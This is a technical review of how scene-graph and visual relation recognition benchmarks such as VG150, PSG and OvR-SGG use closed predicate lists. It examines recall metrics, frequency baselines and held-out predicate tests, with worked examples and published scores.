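# Closed vocabularies in tests of visual relation recognition: what fixed predicate lists can and cannot show

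## How relation recognition is tested, and what a fixed list leaves out

Visual relation recognition is the part of computer vision concerned with how the objects in an image relate to one another. An object detector can find a man and a horse, but a relation recogniser must also work out whether the man is riding the horse, feeding it or just standing beside it. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are sets of images that people have labelled with the right answers. Most of these benchmarks accept answers only from a short list of relation words fixed in advance, called a closed vocabulary. A good score is evidence of how well a system recognises the relations on the list, but it is much weaker evidence, and sometimes none, about relations the list omits. This matters in practice when a developer cites the score as a reason to trust a camera system in traffic.

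A photograph of a street might show four objects: the road, a parked van, a ball under the van, and a child crouching beside the van and reaching under it. A predicate is the word or phrase that names a relation between two of these objects, such as "on" or "reaching under". A triplet combines a subject, a predicate and an object, as in (child, reaching under, van). Order matters, since (van, reaching under, child) would mean that the van is reaching under the child. Together, all the triplets of an image form a scene graph. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) describes traffic scene graphs this way, as road users and other traffic entities plus their pairwise relationships.

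Four objects give twelve ordered pairs, and more than one predicate can be true of a pair. The child is near the van, beside it and reaching under it. Other pairs have no relation worth naming. *Haystack* (2023), which introduced a dataset for rare predicates, notes that a test therefore cannot treat a predicate as false for a pair just because the label is missing.

### From annotations to a score

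Benchmark annotators write down some of the relations they notice in each image, but they never label every pair of objects. In *Scene Graph Generation by Iterative Message Passing*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2017) reported that only 1.6% of the possible object pairs had a relation label in Visual Genome, a collection of 108,077 images with human-written annotations. They then cut the vocabulary to the 150 most frequent object names and 50 predicates, a subset now known as VG150, which reduced the average number of labelled relations per image from 22 to about 6.

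Suppose an annotator writes four triplets for the street photograph: (van, on, road), (child, on, road), (ball, on, road) and (child, reaching under, van). The annotator leaves out (ball, under, van), although it is true. If "reaching under" is too rare to make the final list, the benchmark will also omit the fourth triplet and record only that the van, the child and the ball are on the road.

A model under test outputs triplets with a confidence score for each, and the scorer looks at the K most confident ones. Recall at K, written R@K, is the share of the image's annotated triplets that turn up among them. Lorenz, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *A Review and Efficient Implementation of Scene Graph Generation Metrics*, write it as

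R@K = |G ∩ X_K| / |G|,

where G is the set of annotated triplets and X_K the set of the model's top K. The scorer averages this over all images, usually with K at 20, 50 or 100. Lu, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Relationship Detection with Language Priors*, brought the measure into the field because of the missing labels. If a model outputs (person, taller than, person) and is right, but no annotator wrote it down, a precision-type score counts an error. Recall does not. The price is that a false triplet costs nothing beyond the slot it takes up, so R@K tracks what a model misses and is nearly blind to what it makes up.

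Common predicates dominate recall at K (R@K) because every annotated triplet counts equally. Mean recall at K (mR@K) computes recall for each predicate and then averages the results, so a rare predicate counts as much as a common one such as "on".

Both are easy to work out by hand. Suppose K is 5 and the model's top five triplets for the street photograph are (van, on, road), (child, on, road), (ball, on, road), (child, near, van) and (ball, near, van). Two more street photographs have four annotated triplets each, all with the predicate "on", and the model finds all eight.

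| Photograph | "on" found | "reaching under" found | R@5 | mR@5 within the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child and van | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Second street | 4 of 4 | none annotated | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Third street | 4 of 4 | none annotated | 1.00 | 1.00 |

R@5 for the set is (0.75 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.92. If mR@5 is calculated predicate by predicate over the whole set, "on" has a recall of 11/11 and "reaching under" 0/1, which average to 0.50. Lorenz and colleagues instead average over the predicates within each image and then over the images, which gives (0.50 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.83. The same output can therefore score 0.50 or 0.83, and two papers that both report "mR@5" may not be reporting the same quantity.

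Removing "reaching under" from the list leaves the first photograph with three annotated triplets. The model finds all three, so R@5 and mR@5 both rise to 1.00, even though the model and its output have not changed. Mean recall keeps frequent predicates from outweighing rare ones, but only among predicates on the list. Human baselines are limited to the list in the same way. Lu and colleagues asked crowd workers which of their dataset's 70 predicates held for each of 1,000 object pairs and measured a recall at 50 of 98.1%, which covers only those 70 predicates.

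Real results show a contrast at least as large as the one in the toy set. Xu and colleagues also checked, for every labelled pair, whether the annotated predicate was among their model's five best guesses. It was there 99% of the time for "on" and 90% for "riding", but never for "hanging from" or "over", though both were among the 20 most frequent predicates in the benchmark.

The toy result also depends on a rule in standard R@K that allows only one predicate per ordered pair. A model that submits "near" for the child–van pair cannot also submit "reaching under", and "near" scores as a miss even though it is true. *RelateAnything* (Neau, 2026), a single-author preprint, presents a new relation model and tests it with and without this rule. The model's R@50 on VG150 differs by 11.6 points between the two settings.

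### What the model receives at test time

Scores on the same benchmark vary greatly depending on how much information the model is given. In predicate classification (PredCls), the model gets the image, a box around each object and each object's name, and must predict only the predicates. In scene graph detection (SGDet), it gets only the image and must find the boxes, name the objects and predict the predicates. *Neural Motifs* (2017) also lists an intermediate mode, in which the model gets the boxes but not the names. A detected box normally counts only if its overlap with the annotated box is at least 0.5, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

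With K at 50, Xu and colleagues' model recalled 44.8% of triplets when given boxes and names, 21.7% when given only boxes, and 3.4% from pixels alone. Scores have risen considerably since then, but they still drop when models are given less information. In *Reasoning-Aware Relational Representation Learning for Open-Vocabulary Scene Graph Generation*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report mR@50 scores on VG150. In the first mode, the score is 25.5 for predicates with training labels and 22.5 for predicates without them. In the second, it is 10.4 over all predicates.

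Detection mode is closer to real driving, where a car's software isn't given a labelled box for the child. Its results are harder to interpret, because if the detector misses the van, every triplet involving the van is lost, even though the relation model may be working correctly. The detector's settings matter too. Neau found that changing only its confidence threshold and its cap on the number of boxes moved the highest attainable recall on VG150 by 19 points, while the published methods on the leaderboard in question lay within 4.3 points of one another. Predicate classification avoids these problems, but the object names it supplies can make the relation easy to guess. Someone told only "van" and "road" would guess "on" without seeing the photograph.

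### Four kinds of novelty

Claims that a model "generalises" to "unseen" relations can refer to four different things, and the street photograph can stand for any of them.

A test may differ from the training data only in its images. For example, a model may have trained on many pictures of vans on roads, labelled with the same words, but not on the picture in the test. Any benchmark with separate training and test images tests whether the model can handle this difference. The VG150 test images use the same 50 predicates as the training images, so, as Neau points out, the test contains no new vocabulary for a model trained on VG150.

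In other cases, the words are familiar but their combination is new. Training may have included balls, vans and the predicate "under", but never (ball, under, van). Lu and colleagues tested this with 1,877 relationships that never occurred in training, such as (elephant, stand on, street), although training did include (dog, stand on, street). With boxes and object names supplied, their model's recall at 100 was 47.9% over the whole test set and 8.5% on the unseen combinations. Later papers call recall on unseen combinations "zero-shot recall", which can be confused with recall on unseen predicates. *OvDSGG* (2026), on scene graphs from video, distinguishes the two and uses the term only for unseen triplets. A road hazard can also be a new combination of familiar things. Huang and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree that blocks the road. Vegetation is a known class, and the tree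 is dangerous because of where it lies.

A third possibility is a new word for a known relation. If the training labels use "under" and the test uses "beneath", the model needs to know the synonym but needs no new visual skill. *CAGE-SGG* (2026) notes that "standing on", "resting on" and "supported by" differ in wording but share similar visual evidence of support.

The fourth is a relation that had no training label under any name. For example, nobody marked a child reaching under a vehicle, or anything close to it. Most people have this case in mind when they hear that a system recognises unseen relations, and it is the hardest to isolate. Experimenters usually split the benchmark's predicates into base predicates, which keep their training labels, and novel predicates, whose labels are deleted. Deleting "beneath" while keeping "under" produces novelty of the third kind, whereas deleting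 "reaching under" may produce the fourth. *ReLIC-SGG* (2026), for instance, trains on the frequent predicates and holds out the rare ones, but a rare predicate may still have a near-synonym among the frequent ones.

Testing with deleted labels has two further complications. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Data to Modeling* that the images stay in the training set with an edge missing, so the model has to distinguish a novel relation from "background", meaning pairs with no relation. In the street photograph, the child and the van would still appear during training, but with no relation labelled between them. The model may also have been trained on the word earlier, so a label's absence from this training set does not show that the word is new to the model. Chen and colleagues first train their model on automatically generated scene graphs to give it a general knowledge of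 relations, then fine-tune it without the held-out labels. *OvDSGG* starts from a model already trained on Visual Genome. It therefore keeps that model's base and novel assignments for every category that Visual Genome shares with the second dataset, so that a word labelled in Visual Genome is not treated as novel in the second.

### Open models and closed tests

Researchers describe both models and tests as "open vocabulary", but one can be open without the other. A conventional classifier has one output per listed predicate and can handle only the first two kinds of novelty. An open-vocabulary model can handle words that were missing from its labelled training data. Chen and colleagues' model, OvSGTR, does so by comparing image features with features of candidate words, which the user supplies in a text prompt. *From Pixels to Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language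 model, which takes in images and produces text, to write out the relations.

But the benchmark scores only predicates on its list, not the text the model writes. Li and colleagues add a module that converts the model's word scores into scores for the benchmark's categories, because those categories cover only part of the language. Xiao and colleagues' model writes a chain of reasoning and then a predicate in free text, and a second model compares that text with each predicate on the full list. If the list has "under" and "near" but not "reaching under", either system will label the relation in the street photograph "under", "near" or another listed predicate, whatever the model wrote first.

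Tests also differ in whether they give the model the benchmark's predicates to choose from. If they do, the task is multiple choice, and the model ranks "on", "near", "under" and "reaching under" for the child and the van. Without the list, the model must produce "reaching under" on its own, and the scorer needs a matcher, a rule for deciding whether an answer like "stretching beneath" counts as the same. *Synthetic Visual Genome 2* (2026) uses a language model as the matcher.

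Neau tested the same model with and without a fixed list. Choosing from the 50 predicates of VG150, it reached an R@50 of 53.3; choosing from its own bank of 19,103 phrases, it reached 56.0. The scoring rule also changed. The first run required an exact match, so "wearing" was counted as a miss wherever the annotation read "wears", while the second accepted synonyms. On PSG, a benchmark with 56 predicates, the score fell from 40.1 to 30.5. Because the vocabulary and the scoring rule changed together, the effect of removing the list cannot be isolated from these scores. Both runs were also scored against the benchmark's original annotations, so if its makers had dropped "reaching under", a model would get no credit for producing that phrase.

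Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users take it to measure. A relation test has low construct validity when a system can score well without recognising relations. Neau demonstrates this with a lookup table that uses no image data. Given the true names of two objects, the table returns the predicate most common for that pair of names in the training data. On PSG, the table was right for 50.9% of labelled pairs, while the trained model, which was not given the names, was right for 43.3%. When accuracy was averaged per predicate, the model did better, with 31.6% against the table's 20.7%. The comparison favours the table because it was given the names, but a measure on which a table can outscore a trained model without using the image is a poor measure of visual recognition.

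External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. A benchmark score has external validity only to the extent that the system does about as well on other images, labelled by other people with other words. The evidence on this is discouraging but comes from one preprint, in which Neau estimates that gains measured on the dataset a model was trained on overstate its gains on other datasets by a factor of about five.

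A claim about a vehicle on a real street needs both kinds of validity. A scene with a child beside a van may involve a new image, a new combination, a new word or a relation that nobody ever labelled. A system can cope with a new image and still fail on an unlabelled relation, so readers need to know which kind of novelty a test measured before they can tell what its score supports.

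## Visual Genome: from tens of thousands of relation phrases to fifty

The fifty predicates of VG150 come from annotations that people wrote in their own words. More than 33,000 paid online workers produced these annotations, according to *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016). The researchers had noticed that workers asked to name relations directly kept choosing easy ones, such as (man, wearing, shirt), so they asked for short descriptions of parts of each picture instead. The first worker drew three boxes on an image and wrote a phrase for each, and later workers added new phrases until the image had 50. Software rejected any phrase that was too similar to an earlier one for the same image or to one of the 100 most common phrases in the whole dataset.

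Other workers then turned the phrases into triplets. From "woman in shorts is standing behind the man" they extracted (woman, in, shorts) and (woman, behind, man). A triplet stayed in the dataset if at least two of three further workers judged it correct. Workers chose their own wording, so one could write "stands on" where another wrote "standing on". Krishna and colleagues tried to reduce this variety by mapping words to WordNet, a database that groups synonyms. But WordNet has no prepositions, so the mapping skipped words like "on" and "behind", which make up much of the relation vocabulary.

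### Two counts of the vocabulary

In a preprint that also proposes a competing model, Neau puts the number of distinct predicate strings at 36,549, citing the 2017 journal version of the Visual Genome paper. The 2016 preprint of the Visual Genome paper reports 13,894 unique relationships.

Part of the gap may come from changes to the dataset. The preprint has 108,249 images with about 19 relations each, while Xu and colleagues, a year later, worked with 108,077 images and 22 relations each. An increase of less than a fifth in labels is unlikely to multiply the distinct phrases by 2.6, so the two counts probably also follow different rules, for example on whether "stands on" and "standing on" are one phrase or two. Different rules could also explain why the 40,615 Visual Genome images that Neau used for training contain 17,742 different strings, more than the preprint reports for the entire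 collection. This is an inference from the figures, since neither count comes with a documented reason for the difference.

The choice of count hardly affects what follows. Fifty predicates are 0.36% of the smaller vocabulary and 0.14% of the larger one.

### What the fifty contain

Xu and colleagues cleaned up the object annotations by hand before they made the cut, correcting about 22 boxes or names per image. The predicates kept their redundancy. Newell and Deng (2017), in *Pixels to Graphs by Associative Embedding*, used the same fifty and published recall at 100 for twenty of them, the ten their model found most reliably and the ten it found least. Sorted by meaning, the twenty look like this:

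| Kind of predicate | Predicates, with recall at 100 (%) |
|---|---|
| Clothing | wearing 87.3, wears 77.1 |
| "On" and narrower terms | on 79.3, sitting on 58.4, painted on 2.5, growing on 0.0 |
| "In" and a narrower term | in 61.6, flying in 0.0 |
| Actions | riding 74.1, holding 66.9, carrying 56.1, playing 3.8 |
| Possession and material | has 80.4, of 76.1, made of 3.2 |
| Position | between 2.3, against 1.6 |
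| Connecting words | to 5.5, and 5.4, from 0.0 |

"Wearing" and "wears" mean the same thing, but the benchmark treats them as separate classes. This one relation therefore gets two fiftieths of the weight in a mean over predicates, as much as "riding" and "carrying" combined. The list also includes "and", which is hardly a visual relation.

Broader and narrower terms cause a different problem, because both can be true at once. A person sitting on a chair is also on it. The annotator may have written either, and a model that outputs the other is scored as missing the relation. Chiou's doctoral thesis, *Learning Structured Representations of Visual Scenes* (2022), attributes part of the problem to reporting bias, in which annotators leave out some kinds of label more often than others. In this account, models trained on those annotations tend to output easy predicates rather than informative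 ones, such as (bird, in, room) instead of (bird, flying in, room).

A few words account for most of the labels. According to Newell and Deng, "on" has several orders of magnitude more examples than most other predicates. Going by the figures in Neau's paper, "on", "of" and "in" together make up about half of all relations in the VG150 test set. The skew is milder in PSG, where "on" makes up about a fifth of the training relations. This imbalance explains how Newell and Deng's model recalled 75.2% of the annotated triplets when given boxes and object names, even though its recall on "flying in", "growing on" and "from" was zero. They note that the worst classes have little effect on the total because so few labels use them.

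### What the cut removed

Xu and colleagues open their paper with a man feeding a horse and a man standing by a horse, two kinds of picture that an object detector can barely tell apart. The fifty predicates in the benchmark that came out of their paper do not include "feeding", so the benchmark cannot test the distinction they used as motivation.

Early in their paper, Krishna and colleagues explain that to answer a question about the vehicle in one picture, a computer needs to know that a man is riding a carriage and that a horse is pulling it. The list of fifty includes "riding" but not "pulling". It also omits "jumping over", as well as "kissing", "chatting with" and "talking to", which the paper gives as examples of relations that involve people. The annotation procedure had pushed workers away from (man, wearing, shirt) and towards phrases like these, but selecting predicates by frequency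 brought the vocabulary back to clothing relations and "on".

Xu and colleagues also kept only 150 object names, which cut the average image from 25 objects to 11.5. A triplet disappears if its predicate is off the predicate list or either of its objects is off the object list. The drop from 22 to about 6 relations per image therefore doesn't measure the effect of the predicate list alone.

Other benchmarks also use short predicate lists. GQA, a question-answering dataset built on Visual Genome images, has 311 predicates, PSG has 56, and Open Images, a very large collection with sparse relation labels, has 31. Even GQA's total is only about 2% of the smaller of the two counts for Visual Genome. Length is also only a rough guide to breadth, since a list can grow by adding synonyms as well as new relations. Neau describes GQA's vocabulary as normalised, which should leave fewer duplicates such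 as "wearing" and "wears".

### Why researchers accepted fifty

A conventional classifier needs a fixed set of classes and many examples of each, so it cannot use free-text annotations. Chen, Varma and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Graph Prediction with Limited Labels*, note that each of the top fifty predicates has thousands of labelled examples. Models until then ignored more than 98% of relation categories because those categories had too few labelled examples.

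In their own experiment, they trained an existing scene graph model on Visual Genome with only ten labelled examples per predicate. Given boxes and object names, the model had a recall at 100 of only about 6.6%. The researchers then wrote software that learned simple rules from the ten examples, such as the typical position of one object relative to the other, and used the rules to label many more images. The same model, trained on these extra labels, reached 47.5%. So a longer list was possible, but it required a method that did not exist when Xu and colleagues cut the list to fifty.

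Paying for more labels was not an easy solution either. Chen and colleagues point out that labeling is so tedious that annotators skip relations that seem obvious. Rare predicates are also hard to test, because if one occurs only twice in the test set, a single lucky guess raises its recall from zero to 50%.

Researchers kept using the list partly because a different one would have prevented direct comparison with earlier results. Newell and Deng, for example, used the same categories and the same division into training and test images so that they could make that comparison.

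These are good reasons for a research benchmark to have a short list, but none of them concerns which relations matter to someone who uses the system. The relations that stayed were the most frequent ones in Visual Genome's images, which are photographs that people uploaded to Flickr.

### A table that uses no image data

The lookup table that was right for more of PSG's labelled pairs than Neau's model comes from *Neural Motifs*, which introduced it as the frequency baseline. If n(s, p, o) is the number of times that predicate p links the object names s and o in the training annotations, the table returns

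p̂(s, o) = the predicate p with the largest count n(s, p, o).

Suppose the training set contains 100 pairs of a person and a horse, 60 labelled "riding", 25 "on" and 15 "near". The table returns "riding" for every person and horse. If the test pairs have the same mix, it is right 60% of the time without using the photographs. Its recall is 100% for "riding" and zero for the other two predicates, an average of 33%. On 100 such test pairs, a model that uses the photographs might get 36 of the "riding" pairs right, 10 of the "on" pairs and 6 of the "near" pairs. It would be right on 52 pairs, fewer than the table, but its average recall over the three predicates would be 47%.

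The length of the list also affects the table's score. Suppose the annotators had labelled another 20 pairs with "feeding". The table would have missed all 20, and its accuracy would have been 60 out of 120, or 50%. Deleting "feeding" from the list would remove those pairs and bring accuracy back to 60 out of 100, or 60%. Keeping only the most frequent predicates tends to raise the score in the same way across a dataset, because it removes many of the labels that object names predict badly. The table therefore probably scores higher on the fifty predicates than it would on the original vocabulary.

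The version of the table of counts in *Neural Motifs* used the object names that a detector produced, including wrong ones, instead of the true names. With the extra condition that the two boxes must overlap, it still beat the best earlier scene graph models by 1.4 points of recall, averaged over the test settings. The paper's own trained model beat the table by 2.9 points. A better detector accounts for part of the table's advantage over the earlier models, so the paper also re-ran an earlier method with its own detector for a fairer comparison.

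Neau ran the comparison on VG150, PSG and IndoorVG, a benchmark for indoor robotics, using the true object names each time. Accuracy "per edge" counts every labelled pair once, and accuracy "per predicate" is the average of the accuracies for each predicate. All values are percentages.

| Benchmark | Labelled pairs | Per edge: table | Per edge: model | Per predicate: table | Per predicate: model |
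|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VG150 | 152,535 | 68.4 | 57.7 | 18.9 | 35.1 |
| PSG | 13,623 | 50.9 | 43.3 | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| IndoorVG | 29,175 | 67.9 | 57.3 | 29.8 | 38.4 |

On all three benchmarks, the table does better when scored per edge and worse when scored per predicate, as in the example with the horses.

These results call for some caution because Neau argues that the usual measure is flawed and offers a model that does better on other measures, and the per-predicate columns support that argument. The per-edge columns do not favor Neau's model, however, and *Neural Motifs* had already found object names to be similarly predictive with a different model. Neau also acknowledges that several of the preprint's conclusions rest on a single training run.

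The table had two advantages over the model. It was given the true names, and it was built from the benchmark's own annotations, so it reflects the habits of the people who labelled the test set. The version of the model in this comparison was never trained on the three benchmarks' label sets. The results therefore don't show that trained models in general do worse than a table.

Neau also reports how often the model was right where the table was wrong, which is a better guide to what the image adds. This happened for 6.9% of all labelled pairs on VG150, 12.8% on PSG and 8.2% on IndoorVG. Of the pairs that the table missed, where the annotator wrote something other than the usual relation between the two objects, the model got 22% right on VG150 and about 26% on the other two datasets. The true shares are probably higher, because some of the remaining misses will be synonyms and not real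 errors.

One of Neau's training experiments shows that R@50 can be a poor guide to how well a model recognizes relations. A version trained with a larger share of raw Visual Genome annotations reached an R@50 of 54.3 on VG150, the best result Neau knew of for a model not trained on the benchmark. Choosing among Neau's versions by R@50 would have meant picking this one, even though it scored worst on every measure of rare predicates.

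### How predictable a trained model's answers are

The frequency table shows that object names are enough for a good score, but not that trained models rely on them. To test whether they do, Neau built a second kind of table from the output of the open-vocabulary model OvSGTR. It listed the predicate OvSGTR gave most often for each pair of object names in half of the VG150 test images. Neau then used the table to guess OvSGTR's output on the other half, whether or not that output was correct.

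The guesses matched 87.7% of the predictions from one version of OvSGTR and 89.9% of those from a version with additional pre-training. Someone who knew only the two object categories, such as person and horse, could have named OvSGTR's answer almost nine times out of ten without seeing the photograph. The two versions used 20 and 31 of the fifty predicates on these images, so an open vocabulary does not by itself make a model's answers varied.

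Many relations follow from the objects, as when people wear shirts or cups stand on tables, so a high match does not prove a fault. Neau's model never receives object names, yet a table built from its output matched 69 to 70% of its predictions. VG150's own annotations are about as predictable, since the frequency table matched 68.4% of them. The comparison with OvSGTR is only approximate, because the 68.4% covers annotated pairs with true names, whereas the OvSGTR test used each image's 50 top-scoring pairs with detected names. Still, a gap of about 20 points suggests that OvSGTR's answers are considerably more stereotyped than the annotations people wrote.

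Neau expresses the same contrast as conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the predicate that remains once the two names are known. This entropy was about 0.4 nats for OvSGTR, equivalent to having 1.5 equally likely predicates to choose from, and about 1.2 nats for Neau's model, equivalent to having between three and four.

In a further experiment on 5,000 images, Neau shuffled the object names among the boxes, so that the box around a horse might be named "tree". The share of OvSGTR's predictions that a lookup could reproduce stayed at 85%. Neau concludes that the predicate depends on the names and not on the image. The published numbers don't establish this, because the share also stayed the same, at 67%, for Neau's own model, which never receives the names and so can't have been affected by the shuffle. When every box had the same placeholder name, both shares fell, to 73% and 52%.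 Since the share changes in the same way whether or not a model receives the names, it can't be used to determine whether a model relies on them. A more direct test would count how many of OvSGTR's individual predicates changed when the names did. Without that count, the 88 to 90% is good evidence that OvSGTR's predicates closely track object names, but weaker evidence about how much the image contributes.

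At least one of these models does depend on vision. When Neau ran the new model on features from the wrong photograph, its per-edge accuracy on VG150 fell from 57.7% to about 25%. Its per-predicate accuracy, which gives rare relations more weight, fell proportionally further, from 35.1% to between 4 and 5%. The frequency table also depends on vision, because somebody had to look at each picture to supply the true names. A car's software has to get those names from a detector, and every error in them would lead it to the wrong row of the table.

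For a child and a parked van, such a table would return whichever predicate annotators had used most often for that pair, perhaps "near". It would return the same word whether the child was walking past the van or reaching under it.

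## Held-out predicates: the test called open-vocabulary

A lookup table built from training labels can return only the predicates that appear in those labels. To test whether a model can recognize other predicates, researchers delete the training labels for some of the predicates in a benchmark. They call this an open-vocabulary test, although the list of predicates stays fixed and the model receives all of it.

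### How "unseen" changed its meaning

When Lu and colleagues tested unseen relationships in 2016, they meant new combinations of familiar words, such as (elephant, stand on, street).

By 2022 the term "open-vocabulary" also covered objects, as in *Towards Open-Vocabulary Scene Graph Generation with Prompt-based Finetuning* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2022). According to Chen and colleagues, who developed the open-vocabulary model OvSGTR, this line of work introduced object classes without training labels but kept the predicates the same. Xiao and colleagues, however, cite the 2022 paper for the requirement to recognise unseen predicates, so usage is not settled.

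Chen and colleagues tested held-out objects by removing the labels for 30% of VG150's object classes. Their results suggest that this mostly tests the object detector. Xu and colleagues' 2017 model recalled 51.2% of the triplets with novel objects when it was given the objects' boxes and names, but none when it had to find and name the objects itself. OvSGTR, which starts from a detector that accepts object names as text (Grounding DINO), recalled up to 17.3% when it also had to find and name them.

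The next tests covered unseen predicates. In *Expanding Scene Graph Boundaries* (2024), the conference paper that introduced OvSGTR, Chen and colleagues deleted relation labels and left the objects in place. They called this setting open-vocabulary relation-based scene graph generation (OvR-SGG), and later papers treat it as a standard test. A harder variant deletes the labels for some objects as well as some predicates. On novel predicates, the strongest version of OvSGTR has a recall at 50 of 22.9% in OvR-SGG and 17.2% in the harder variant.

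### Scoring a predicate through its name

A conventional classifier learns separate weights for each predicate, so it can't learn to output one whose labels are missing. OvSGTR compares vectors instead. It combines the features of the two objects with a learned "relation query" and passes them through a small network, which produces a vector e for the pair. A text encoder turns the predicate's name t into another vector, E(t), and a further layer f converts that vector to the same length as e. The score is the dot product of the two:

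s = ⟨e, f(E(t))⟩.

In a toy version with two numbers per vector, suppose the ball and the van from the street photograph have e = (2, 1). If the name "on" has the vector (1, −1) and "under" has (0.5, 1.5), their scores are 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so the model ranks "under" higher. The predicate "beneath" had no training labels, but its name still has a vector, say (0.6, 1.4), which gives it a score of 1.2 + 1.4 = 2.6. This is close to the score for "under" because the text encoder places the two words close together. "Reaching under" also gets a score, but training may not have moved pairs like the child and the van towards that phrase.

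*Scene-Graph ViT*, by Salzmann, Ryll and colleagues, uses the same principle with a simpler pair vector, the sum of a subject vector and an object vector. It embeds predicates separately from object names, whereas some earlier models embedded the description of a whole triplet. With 150 object names and 50 predicates, it has to embed only 200 pieces of text instead of more than a million possible triplets.

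Deleting the labels for held-out predicates leaves the affected pairs in the training images, where they count as having no relation. Training therefore teaches the model to reject the relations it will be tested on. Chen and colleagues found that recall at 50 on the novel predicates in their validation images fell from 10.8% to 0.3% after they fine-tuned the model on VG150.

Their remedy was to keep a frozen copy of the earlier model as a "teacher". For pairs without a label, they penalised any difference between the features of the new model and those of the teacher:

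L = L_labels + λ L_teacher,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, recall on the novel predicates finished at 11.5%, slightly above where it had started.

### The OvR-SGG protocol

The test has five steps:

1. Chen and colleagues chose 15 of VG150's 50 predicates at random as novel predicates. The other 35 are the base predicates.
2. They deleted every training triplet with a novel predicate but kept the objects, which left 44,333 training images.
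3. They took a model that had already learned relations from automatically generated scene graphs and fine-tuned it on the remaining labels.
4. At test time, they gave the model an image and a text prompt that contained the object names and all 50 predicates, including the 15 novel ones.
5. They calculated recall over all 50 predicates and again over the 15 novel ones.

Most published results use detection mode. Even in this mode, the prompt in step 4 supplies "riding", so the model only has to score it higher than the 49 alternatives rather than generate it.

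The predicates held out at random were "on", "in", "of", "for", "riding", "eating", "playing", "says", "wears", "attached to", "belonging to", "part of", "painted on", "walking in" and "walking on". Since "wearing" stayed among the base predicates, "wears" is a new word for a relation with plenty of training labels. "Riding" is a better candidate for a new relation, at least judging by the VG150 labels.

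Xiao and colleagues use two splits. In detection mode they follow Chen and colleagues' split, but when they supply boxes and object names they use one from an earlier method called EPIC. The EPIC split has 15 novel predicates, including "using", "across", "mounted on" and "growing on". Only five predicates, among them "eating" and "part of", are novel in both splits, and "on", "of" and "in" are novel only in Chen and colleagues' split.

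Comparing papers without checking the split can be badly misleading. With boxes and names supplied, OvSGTR's best recall at 50 on novel predicates is 47.4%. Xiao and colleagues list 20.8% for PE-NET with RAHP, a conventional relation model combined with a newer prompting method. The novel predicates include "on" in the first result but not in the second, so the 27-point gap doesn't show which model is better.

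### Published scores

The scores below are percentages for detection mode on Chen and colleagues' split. They come from Chen and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Neau, who re-ran OvSGTR and added a relation model of his own. VS³, from 2023, accepts new object names but has a fixed set of predicates. RAHP, INOVA and ACC, all from 2025, build on text matching. OwSGG, also from 2025, uses a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters.

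| Method | R@50, all 50 predicates | R@50, 15 novel | mR@50, 15 novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS³ | 15.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OvSGTR, smaller image encoder | 20.5 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| OvSGTR with RAHP | 20.5 or 21.5 | 15.6 | 3.0 |
| INOVA | 24.8 | 20.0 | not reported |
| ACC | 24.0 | 19.2 | 2.5 |
| OvSGTR, larger encoder, more pre-training | 27.9 | 22.9 | not reported |
| ACC with Xiao and colleagues' model | 19.6 | 9.9 | 6.7 |
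| OwSGG | not reported | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Neau's model, novel labels deleted | 22.4 | 11.8 | 7.2 |

Several rows should be read with caution. Neau's figure for RAHP's first score differs by one point from that of Xiao and colleagues, but their other published recall figures for RAHP agree, so one of them has probably copied a digit wrongly. Neau's comparison omits the strongest version of OvSGTR. Xiao and colleagues say their results cover the full VG150 test set, but their recall figures for OvSGTR match those Chen and colleagues obtained on a reduced set of 14,700 images. OwSGG's recall and mean recall are almost identical, which would be surprising on such an unbalanced set of predicates.

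Which method looks best depends largely on the measure used. When Xiao and colleagues applied their model to the boxes, names and candidate pairs that ACC had produced, recall on the novel predicates fell by almost half, from 19.2% to 9.9%, but mean recall on the same predicates rose from 2.5% to 6.7%.

Vision-language models can also do the task without training on VG150. Xiao and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model this way on the EPIC split, with boxes and names supplied. As in their full system, a second model matched Qwen3-VL's text to the 50 predicates. Mean recall at 50 on the novel predicates was 22.9%, compared with 15.7% for PE-NET with RAHP and 22.5% for their own fully trained system. But training raised mean recall over all 50 predicates from 19.4% to 24.6%.

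These scores partly measure how a method balances the two groups of predicates. Xiao and colleagues adjust each predicate's score by how often it occurs with the two object names in the training data. A novel predicate has no such counts, so they give it the average value from its five nearest base predicates. When they replaced these averages with one small constant, mean recall on the novel predicates dropped from 22.5% to 2.3%, with the same trained model and images.

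### Three words that decide the novel score

The 15 novel predicates in Chen and colleagues' split are 30% of the list, but Neau found that they make up 55% of the relations in the test set. "On", "of" and "in" account for 93% of those relations. A model that recognised only these three predicates could reach a novel recall of about 93%, but its mean recall would be 20%, because it would score 100% on three predicates and zero on the other twelve.

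OvSGTR's results follow this pattern at a much lower level. In Neau's re-run, its novel recall at 50 was 13.2% and its novel mean recall was 1.9%. It scored above zero on only 3 of the 15 novel predicates, so its average recall on those three was 9.5%. For the other twelve, including at least some that most people would consider real relations, the model recovered nothing among its top 50 triplets. Xiao and colleagues report a similar mean recall of 1.8%, so an error in Neau's evaluation is unlikely to explain the low mean.

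Missed objects may explain part of this. For example, recall for "eating" could be low because the detector misses the food. But missed objects can't explain all of it, because Neau's model scored above zero on 8 of the 15 when tested on boxes and names from the same OvSGTR detector.

Neau reached that result by retraining his model. The released version had learned from relation labels that used all 50 of VG150's predicates, although none of those labels came from VG150 itself. He removed the 15 novel predicates and their synonyms from the training data, so that deleting "wears", for instance, would not leave the same relation in place under another name. Recall at 50 on the novel predicates fell from 24.1% to 11.8%, and recall over all 50 predicates fell from 27.9% to 22.4%.

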